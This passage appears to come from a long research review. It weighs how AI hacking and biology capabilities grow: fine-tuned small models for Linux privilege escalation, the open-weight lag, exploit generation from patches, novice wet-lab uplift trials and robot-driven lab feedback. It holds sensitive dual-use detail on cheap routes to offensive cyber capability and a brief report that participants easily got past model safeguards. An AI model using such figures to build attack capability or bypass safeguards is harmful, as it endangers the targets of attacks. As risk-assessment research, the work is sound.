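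The biology half of the study also didn't test training on slow feedback. Its tests involved no laboratory work, only written questions with reference answers or marking schemes, which a computer can grade in seconds. The study therefore compares two sets of easily graded tasks, whereas the prediction concerns tasks where checking success is slow or noisy.

The hacking score may have stayed flat because easy checks had already produced most of their benefit before the experiment began. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on general computer tasks, and most of the failures that the researchers saw weren't specific to security. The model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. It had already practised avoiding such mistakes a great deal, so another 264 puzzles, a sixth of the number of tasks in Xiaomi's run, may have added little.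 If so, the third prediction should apply only to practice that a model hasn't yet had.

METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six and partially addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for reaching "High", one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore tell that the trained model was generally no better than o3, but not how close either model was to the threshold.

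The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. The training tasks included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model worked through a simple program. METR also wasn't asked about an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on.

### A small model trained for one task

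Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Vienna got a much larger gain from a much smaller model. *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards* studies one step of an attack, in which an intruder with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine gains full administrative control. A program can check whether this has happened, and the practice machine is easy to reset.

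Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, PrivEsc-LLM, and tested it on 12 scenarios kept out of training, with ten runs of each. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded within 20 rounds in 115 of 120 runs (95.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 in 117 (97.5%), which is too close to rank the two models. Each success cost more than 100 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6.

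A revised version of the paper tests a newly trained model against a newer competitor and reports results for each stage of training. Before this training, the small model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Learning from examples of successful attempts raised this to 79.2%, and practice against the automatic check raised it to 93.3%. The rewards accounted for about 14 of the 52 points gained, and imitation for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, but each success cost 18 cents, against about a fifth of a cent for PrivEsc-LLM.

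Normann and colleagues estimate that the computing to train the final model cost about $121, which the savings over Opus 4.7 would cover after about 700 successes. This figure excludes the many comparison models they trained and the researchers' time, so it understates what a first attempt would cost somebody else.

The test also closely resembled the training. Ten of the 12 scenarios involved families of weakness that the model had practised, though with different details, and it solved all ten in every run. On the only family withheld entirely from training, it failed eight of ten runs. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model without special training for this work, solved that scenario in all ten runs.

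An even larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached 99.2% on the whole benchmark without the specialised training. Outsiders therefore already had access to this ability, and specialisation put it into a model small enough for a consumer graphics card, at less than half the cost per success. That would appeal equally to an attacker who wants to make many attempts without any provider watching and to a company that wants to test its own machines without sending private data to anyone.

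Every machine in the benchmark had a weakness, so the results don't show how much effort the model would waste in real use on machines that have none, or whether it would stop at a sensible point.

### What $36 of computing can do

Automatic checks also have uses besides training. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one data-centre chip, or about $36 of computing, and no outside help. (This is Boyi Wei of Princeton, not the Jason Wei of the verifier's law.) They tested a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% of them on an average first attempt. The budget was enough to raise this by more than 40%, which means a success rate above 81%.

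Much of the gain came without any change to the model. The most effective method was to have the model revise its instructions after each failure and try again, but repeating the task also helped a lot. The headline figure compares one attempt with several, so some improvement was inevitable. If all the tasks were equally hard, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 58% to 1 − 0.42², or 82%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so reaching 82% takes more than two attempts.

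The team also retrained the model on its own successful attempts. There were only 33, but the model still improved on tasks it hadn't seen. Longer training made its attempts more alike, though, which reduced the benefit of making many. An attacker who can retry freely may therefore prefer a model trained for less time, whose attempts vary more.

These gains depend on the attacker being able to start again after a failed attempt. Some targets, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures, retain the effects of earlier attempts. For these, Wei and colleagues count only the first attempt, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. That requires more computing and practice tasks that resemble the target, and the gains were smaller when the computing budget was small.

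### Why the gains differ so much

The experiments look less contradictory when compared side by side. The table also includes GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai made by further training its own open-weight model, GLM-5.2.

| | gpt-oss | PrivEsc-LLM, revised version | Eight GPU-hours | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Already well practised | Small, 41% on the test | Mid-sized, 58% on the test | Large and already well practised |
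| Practice | 264 hacking puzzles of many kinds | One step of an attack | School-level puzzles | Coding, office and security work at company scale |
| Distance from practice to test | Harder puzzles | Mostly the same families | Same competition | A separate exploit benchmark |
| Result | Within the margin of error | 93% | Above 81%, with retries | From 24.4% to 54.4% |
| Computing cost | Unpublished, for an attacker with $1 million or more | $121 | Under $36 | Unpublished |

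Differences in breadth explain much of the gap in performance between the Linux benchmark and professional hacking puzzles. Ten families of weakness cover most of the Linux benchmark, and a small model can learn that many. Professional puzzles range from cryptography to web applications, and a new one may require a trick that appeared in none of the practice puzzles.

The starting model matters because a model learns most from tasks it solves only some of the time. The Vienna team's model could already solve some of its training tasks some of the time. OpenAI's model already did well on the school-level puzzles, so it probably had little left to learn from many of them, while it would need hundreds of attempts to solve most of the professional ones. Whether any gain appears then depends on how closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks. The same trained PrivEsc-LLM would appear to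 succeed if tested on the task families it practised and to fail if tested on the one it didn't.

GLM-5.3 shows that enough further training can still greatly improve a strong model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of tasks, without changing the design or training a new model from scratch, and the score on *ExploitBench* more than doubled. The parameters of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another organisation with similar resources could also have started from it. Z.ai deliberately included security tasks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports. But it expanded the training on coding tasks at the same time, so it is unclear from the result which of the two raised the exploit score.

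The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published part of the comparison needed to separate the effect of security-related data from that of general coding practice. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training for the version it planned to publish. On the company's own test of writing exploits for recent flaws, a version trained with the data solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the version with the data removed solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but most of the skill remained, which supports the view that hacking skill transfers from general coding. Moonshot didn't report results for a version that also went without the coding practice, and outsiders can't check the test.

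Moonshot's result suggests that an outsider who trained a strong general model further on security tasks would improve it modestly, at least on tasks of that difficulty. Large gains are possible for those who want one narrow skill in a small model or can afford to train on Z.ai's scale.

The third prediction has some support within hacking, but these experiments don't test it across fields. Such a test would require training one model on hacking, laboratory work and persuasion, with the same budget for each. Nobody could judge laboratory attempts fast enough for this training, and for persuasion the usual substitute for measuring success is a second model's prediction of what convinces people.

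Outsiders will probably struggle most to get practice tasks. The starting model is free, and the computing for a narrow skill is cheap, but somebody has to build many varied tasks and make sure each one checks success correctly. Even OpenAI used only 264 tasks for hacking, which Wallace and colleagues considered a small and incomplete set. They also note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Companies such as Bugcrowd sell practice environments by the thousand, so a well-funded buyer can get tasks more easily than a lone criminal can.

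### How far open models trail closed ones

Outsiders also gain capability without training anything whenever a developer releases a better open-weight model. AISI measures how long they have to wait, called the open-weight lag, by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches its results. It compared models on 70 of its short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks.

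On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found them 6 to 10 months behind closed models. If the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed model can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can.

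| Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models of January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI combines different tests from AISI's, so the figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since June. But open models do seem to lag further in hacking than in other skills. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, they have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. The jump by closed models in April could plausibly explain the larger lag in hacking, and AISI had warned that its June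 result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, reached full code execution on none of the 41 flaws in *ExploitBench*. The most capable closed models did so on 20, on average. Kimi K3 also completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

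Yet Kimi K3 completed that network attack in one of ten attempts, three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that it could solve long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. The lag is shorter when measured by first success than by average performance, and a defender may care more about the first success.

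The lag also depends on the skill. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws in source code, slightly above Claude Mythos 5, but on *ExploitBench* it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. That benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3 didn't necessarily fully exploit half of the flaws. These results suggest that open models have caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, though the first test may be too easy to separate the best models.

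Anthropic researchers see a smaller gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only four months after Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index places it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a stake in how dangerous open release appears. Still, the two findings are compatible, because a model can have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview and succeed less often.

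### Training a model or waiting for the next one

Waiting for the next open-weight release has been a good strategy for anyone who wants general hacking skill. In June, a group could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% on *ExploitBench*. About ten weeks later, Z.ai was due to publish free of charge the parameters of GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high. To do better through its own training, the group would have had to match a company's whole training effort in those ten weeks, then repeat it for the next release.

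GLM-5.3 is already useful to an attacker as released. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent releases of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. At that price, an attacker who wants a browser exploit has little reason to train the model further.

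Training makes more sense for someone who will repeat one narrow task thousands of times, or who needs a model that runs on cheap hardware. Some defenders are in this position. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code. PrivEsc-LLM and IBM researchers' CyberPal models were also built for security work. Hugging Face, however, used the general-purpose GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

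These examples come from companies and academics, who have reasons to publish. Criminals and intelligence agencies rarely describe how they prepared a model, and an investigator who sees only the attack may not be able to tell a specialised model from an ordinary one. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 didn't train an open model or wait for a better one, because it could already get Claude, a closed model, to do most of the work.

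## Laboratory trials with novices

If the first prediction is right, laboratory skill should grow more slowly than hacking skill. Nobody has measured the growth of laboratory skill the way AISI measures hacking horizons, so the best evidence comes from uplift trials with beginners.

### Questions on paper

Models overtook specialists on written biology questions in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti notes in a post for METR. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which test-takers must select every true statement in a list, so they are unlikely to answer correctly by guessing.

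Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI helps beginners with biology tasks. Ten people from outside the sciences answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, worked on longer computer tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

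The models alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. AI gave no measurable benefit on a long virology task for which every participant had received the key scientific paper, perhaps because finding that paper would otherwise have been much of the work. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

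### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest laboratory trial used models of the same generation and found a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters off. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

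The five tasks represented techniques needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and were kept separate. Each task came with a goal but no method, so participants had to work out a procedure, pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

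The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three-quarters of the time (P = 0.759).

The table shows the task results reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* alongside the success rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial.

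| Task | Internet only | With AI | Assumed in planning, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 53% and 58% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 59% and 86% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 42% and 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 19% and 40% |

AI helped most clearly with cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Its success rate was also higher, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance overall (P = 0.059) but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through the steps in sequence and anyone who got further was counted at several of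 them.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is likely, but a small harm is possible.

### What nine successes can establish

Only nine people completed the core workflow, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Its designers wanted a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 40%, which required about 75 people in each group. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have put the AI group at 12%.

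The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. If AI had given each novice a 27% chance, four or fewer successes among 77 novices would occur about once in a million trials.

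The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. Going by these medians, the virologists expected a smaller proportional benefit from AI than the superforecasters did. Surprisingly for people who know the work, their larger mistake was overestimating what a beginner could do without AI.

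Models helped beginners in the laboratory less than people expected, but achieved strong test scores by themselves sooner than predicted. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters expected certain AI capabilities that would raise biological risk to arrive no earlier than 2030, although some already existed.

### Days of waiting and many ways to fail

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that illustrates how laboratory feedback works. The researchers asked ten employees without laboratory experience to put a gene into bacteria and get them to make a protein. All ten had internet access, and five also had ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, and the first two generally ended with an overnight wait. Someone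 who made a mistake on the first afternoon would find out the next morning, when no colonies had grown.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three successes in the group without AI, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two.

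Waiting for results limits how often a person, or a model in training, can learn from a mistake. In Active Site's trial, participants could get a sequencing result for their DNA within 24 hours, but only after several earlier steps had worked.

It is also hard to tell why an experiment failed. *LabVLA* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, lists drifting equipment, variable reagents and contamination among the problems that clean tests leave out. Suppose half of all novices have a sound plan, a sound plan still fails 59% of the time because of errors at the bench, and an unsound plan always fails. One failure then raises the chance that the plan is unsound from 50% to only 63%. Three independent failures raise it to 83%, but if each attempt takes a week, that takes three weeks. Finding the cause is much quicker with software, because a failed program usually fails the same way when it is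 run again.

Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes the muscle memory and sense memory that people pick up by working beside a mentor. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, possibly because a video shows what the hands should do. While preparing the Los Alamos study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none.

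### Bad plans as well as clumsy hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also mattered in Active Site's trial, whose result many people had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the main barrier. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on DNA assembly, where participants first had to decide which pieces to join and by what method, a step done entirely on a computer.

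The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded at the bench. The original count implied a success rate of 21%.

If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA correctly, or 32% of the AI group instead of the actual 16%. This estimate is optimistic, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Virus production would also have remained an obstacle. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at it, so no more than 18% could have completed the whole core workflow.

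Choosing the pieces has a definite answer that software can check in seconds. Under the verifier's law, models should improve at it sooner than at bench work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and that older models did worse on badly written questions. These results fit the law, but broader gains in reasoning could also explain them.

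Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, although Active Site plans to repeat its own. Forecasters who had seen the first result predicted a median success rate of 7% with AI in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the transcript analysis came out.

### Learning biology without a laboratory

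Models can learn a great deal of biology without having their answers tested in a laboratory because people have already done the experiments. A trainer can turn a result that took months to obtain into a written question, like those in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, that a computer grades immediately. The trainer can then use that question thousands of times.

This explains how test scores could rise quickly while laboratory feedback stayed slow. It also suggests that gains should be smaller where the answer isn't on record or the question doesn't point to the relevant facts. *LABBench2* (2026) tests this by asking for open answers and making models work with files and searches. It reports accuracy 26% to 46% lower than on an older test of the same skills, depending on the model.

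Deciding what to do next is harder still. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, and the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of them. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, but they often failed to see which fact mattered.

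*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study of agents operating an atomic-force microscope, in which skill at answering questions didn't reliably carry over to laboratory work.

Published papers are an incomplete guide to everyday laboratory work, partly because they show selected results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data, and notes that this work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) uses notebooks, instrument files and other research records to build 52 simulated laboratories. In many of them, an agent can order experiments within a budget and a second agent returns the results. Tests like these allow more laboratory judgement to be checked quickly, but the checks still depend on past data, and new data would have to come from people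 or robotic laboratories.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

One objection to these trials is that experts are more dangerous than novices and will benefit from AI earlier. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason their novices gained so little from models with high test scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science. If safety policies take effect only after a trial shows that novices can succeed, more skilled people may already have had dangerous help for years.

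Results from written planning exercises support part of this objection. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to plan a catastrophic scenario. Those who had Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those who had only the internet scored 0.37. No plan was fully workable. By mid-2026, researchers had published about eleven trials of AI assistance in biology, but almost all took place at a computer, and none seems to have tested experts doing laboratory work.

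The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass harm, regardless of training. Among 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists, there would then be 100 dangerous novices and, on average, 0.1 dangerous experts. The novices as a group would be the greater threat unless an expert was more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed. Experts could easily have that large an advantage today. Only about 6% of Active Site's participants completed three separate core tasks, in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied, and a real attempt would be much harder. The argument from numbers becomes stronger as AI raises a novice's chance of success above zero.

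The objection is therefore a good reason to test experts as well, but such trials are harder to run. Righetti, a senior author of Active Site's trial, points out that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Because experts also differ greatly in experience, researchers could have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's results. It is also unclear how much AI would help experts with laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

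### From uplift to a growth rate

A trial with experts would still not show how fast AI improves at biology, because an uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model at one point in time. The result depends on the information the model can provide, how well users elicit it, and their manual skill. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, yet participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

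A model can improve a lot without raising uplift much. Suppose that a novice succeeds only if the plan is sound and the bench work goes well, and that bench work goes well 41% of the time. If a better model raises the share of sound plans from 48% to 96%, the success rate rises from 20% to 39%. Even a model whose plans were always sound could add only two more points, unless it also improved the bench work. Trials of successive models would then show novices' success levelling off while the models' written knowledge kept growing.

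The low uplift in 2025 is only indirect evidence for the first prediction. It fits the idea that slow checks hold back laboratory skill, but uplift would also be low if the model's advice were improving quickly and novices couldn't carry it out. To estimate a growth rate, researchers would have to repeat the trial with successive models, keeping the participants' training and equipment the same.

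They would also need more people. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, over three times as many as in 2025. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and by Righetti's count, developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, and says the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them.

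## Laboratory feedback made faster by automation

The fourth prediction is that AI improves faster in a field once checking success becomes easier. Biology is a good field for testing this because some laboratory tasks give results much sooner than others, and robots and software can shorten the wait further. Several projects from late 2025 and 2026, all using harmless materials, show how much faster the feedback can get and what errors come with it.

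### A task chosen for its feedback

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method of joining DNA. Scientists join a gene to a ring of carrier DNA, put the product into bacteria and count the colonies that grow. A better method produces more colonies from the same amount of DNA.

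OpenAI chose this task partly because success is easy to measure. Unlike a living cell, the reaction has known ingredients, and within one or two days it produces a single number to maximise. There is still plenty to discover, because the ingredients and temperatures affect one another. By most of Wei's properties, the task is about as easy to check as wet-lab work gets, so the result is a poor guide to biology in general.

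GPT-5 proposed 44 variants of the joining reaction over five rounds, with 8 to 10 in each round. Scientists carried out every reaction and uploaded the colony counts, and the best results went into the next prompt. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave no other guidance. In a separate round, the model proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The best joining reaction and the best uptake method together produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard procedure.

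Repeated feedback accounts for little of that gain. Five rounds of work on the joining reaction contributed a factor of 2.6, while a single round on the uptake step contributed a factor of 36. In that single round, the scientists kept the best of 13 suggestions, whose main change was to concentrate the bacteria before adding the DNA. The new joining reaction is more interesting scientifically because it combines two proteins that OpenAI believes nobody had used together in a laboratory method, but OpenAI doesn't expect it to replace the simpler standard method for most purposes.

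The scientists measured each variant only once during the search, and many of the best ones did less well when retested, as one would expect after picking the highest of many noisy results. If a single colony count is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the best of 44 variants that were no better than the standard would appear about 2.4 times as good, close to the real gain of 2.6. Only the repeat tests, with three measurements each, could show that the gain was real.

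A robot could eventually do the scientists' lab work. Red Queen Bio and a partner built one that follows instructions in plain English and tested it on an early variant of the method. The variant's improvement over the standard method was 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did. The robot produced about a tenth as many colonies as people did, so it was good enough to compare the two methods but not to get the best results from either.

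### Six rounds in six months

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), automated far more of the work. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 recipes in four copies, robots mixed and incubated them, and an instrument measured how much protein each recipe had made. People mainly prepared the supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines.

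Over six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The six rounds took six months, although the incubation usually took only 20 hours. The laboratory tested about 4,900 recipes a month, seven times the 670 biological tests assumed earlier for a month with $1 million, but it completed only one round of learning a month, while the earlier estimate allowed for two. The last three rounds were faster but still took two months, or about 20 days each.

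The reactions still required much human work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures, bought ingredients the model had proposed and changed stock solutions the machines were dispensing inaccurately. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often differed by more than 40%, and these changes reduced the typical variation to 17%. Without them, the model would have been learning largely from dispensing errors.

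It is also unclear how much of the saving came from feedback. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access and a paper describing the previous record, and the staff supplied better DNA and cell extract. Smith and colleagues did not test the same model with these advantages but with slower results or none. The study is therefore consistent with the fourth prediction but is only a weak test of it.

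Both GPT-5 projects gave the model earlier results to read, which is a form of run-time search. Smith and colleagues say their laboratory produces enough data for reinforcement learning. The six rounds produced about 4% as many recipes as there were attempts in Xiaomi's training run, but those attempts covered 1,568 tasks, while the recipes were all for a single task. A model trained on them might become very good at this mixture and learn little else. Even one of the best recipes had limited reach, since only six of the 12 other proteins the team tried to make with it appeared on a standard gel test.

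### Designing proteins with predicted results

Software can shorten the wait for results much more than robots can, by predicting what researchers would otherwise have to measure in the laboratory. Protein design depends heavily on such predictions. To make a small protein that binds to a chosen target, designers generate many candidates on a computer, predict which will bind, and order only the most promising ones for testing.

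OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory evidence of binding for all five targets tried. GPT-6.2 proposed protein shapes using reasoning and ordinary code, then specialist models wrote the amino-acid sequences and filtered the candidates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that a partner company built and tested 322 of the candidates and 35 of them (10.9%) bound. One target accounted for 18 of those successes and another for only one, so the average is a poor guide to the success rate for a new target.

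Anthropic had run a larger test in August, described in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Claude models designed proteins for 16 targets, with no human input into any design decision. They used open-source specialist software and had 24 to 48 hours for each campaign. Two outside laboratories tested the designs and found that 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound to their targets. The two companies used different targets and methods, so Anthropic's higher rate doesn't show that Claude is the better designer.

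These rates matter for training as well as for drug discovery. According to Shanehsazzadeh, early design projects had to screen between 10,000 and 100,000 candidates to find any that worked. If one candidate in 10,000 binds, a batch of 16 has about one chance in 600 of containing a success, so a model can almost never learn from the laboratory result which designs to imitate. If 11% bind, the chance that the batch contains both successes and failures is about 84%. Better prediction and design software has made each physical test far more informative, though the test itself is no faster. This is probably the best support from biology for the fourth prediction, although the effects of the two kinds of software are hard to separate because they improved together.

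### Assays, predictions and rubrics

An assay is a physical measurement, such as a colony count or a binding test. The alternatives to an assay are a computer's prediction of that measurement and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a person or language model uses to judge a plan.

| Check | Time for a result | Main error | Likely effect of optimising against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assay | Hours to days | Noise, and test conditions unlike the intended use | Lucky results, or designs that work only in the test |
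| Computer prediction | Seconds to minutes | Wrong about designs unlike those it learned from | Designs that the software overrates |
| Written rubric | Seconds to minutes | Rewards plans that look sound to an expert | Well-argued plans that fail at the bench |

An assay can mislead even when the instrument works perfectly. Smith and colleagues screened recipes in tiny wells but tested the finalists in larger tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. Of the six finalists, the one with the highest yield in the wells was only the fifth cheapest in the tubes, and the cheapest in the tubes had the lowest yield in the wells. The exact order means little because yields in the wells varied a lot between repeats, but the small-scale test was still an imperfect substitute for the larger one. In Anthropic's study, one target protein clumped together during testing, and neither laboratory could tell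 whether any of the 120 designs for it had bound.

Even a correct measurement can be misinterpreted. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, had to revise its claims about new materials in January 2026. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) considers physical experiments the strongest check available to an AI researcher, but warns that an agent can get a real result and still invent the explanation for it. A model that learns the wrong reason for a success may have trouble repeating it elsewhere.

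Computer predictions have larger errors. Shanehsazzadeh tested several predictors on 3,532 existing designs, of which 391 bound. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.1, a widely used predictor scored 0.55 and the best combination 0.66. Claude then chose its own designs by a score of this kind, and almost three-quarters of them failed to bind. The ranking was still useful, because 49% of the designs ranked first did bind.

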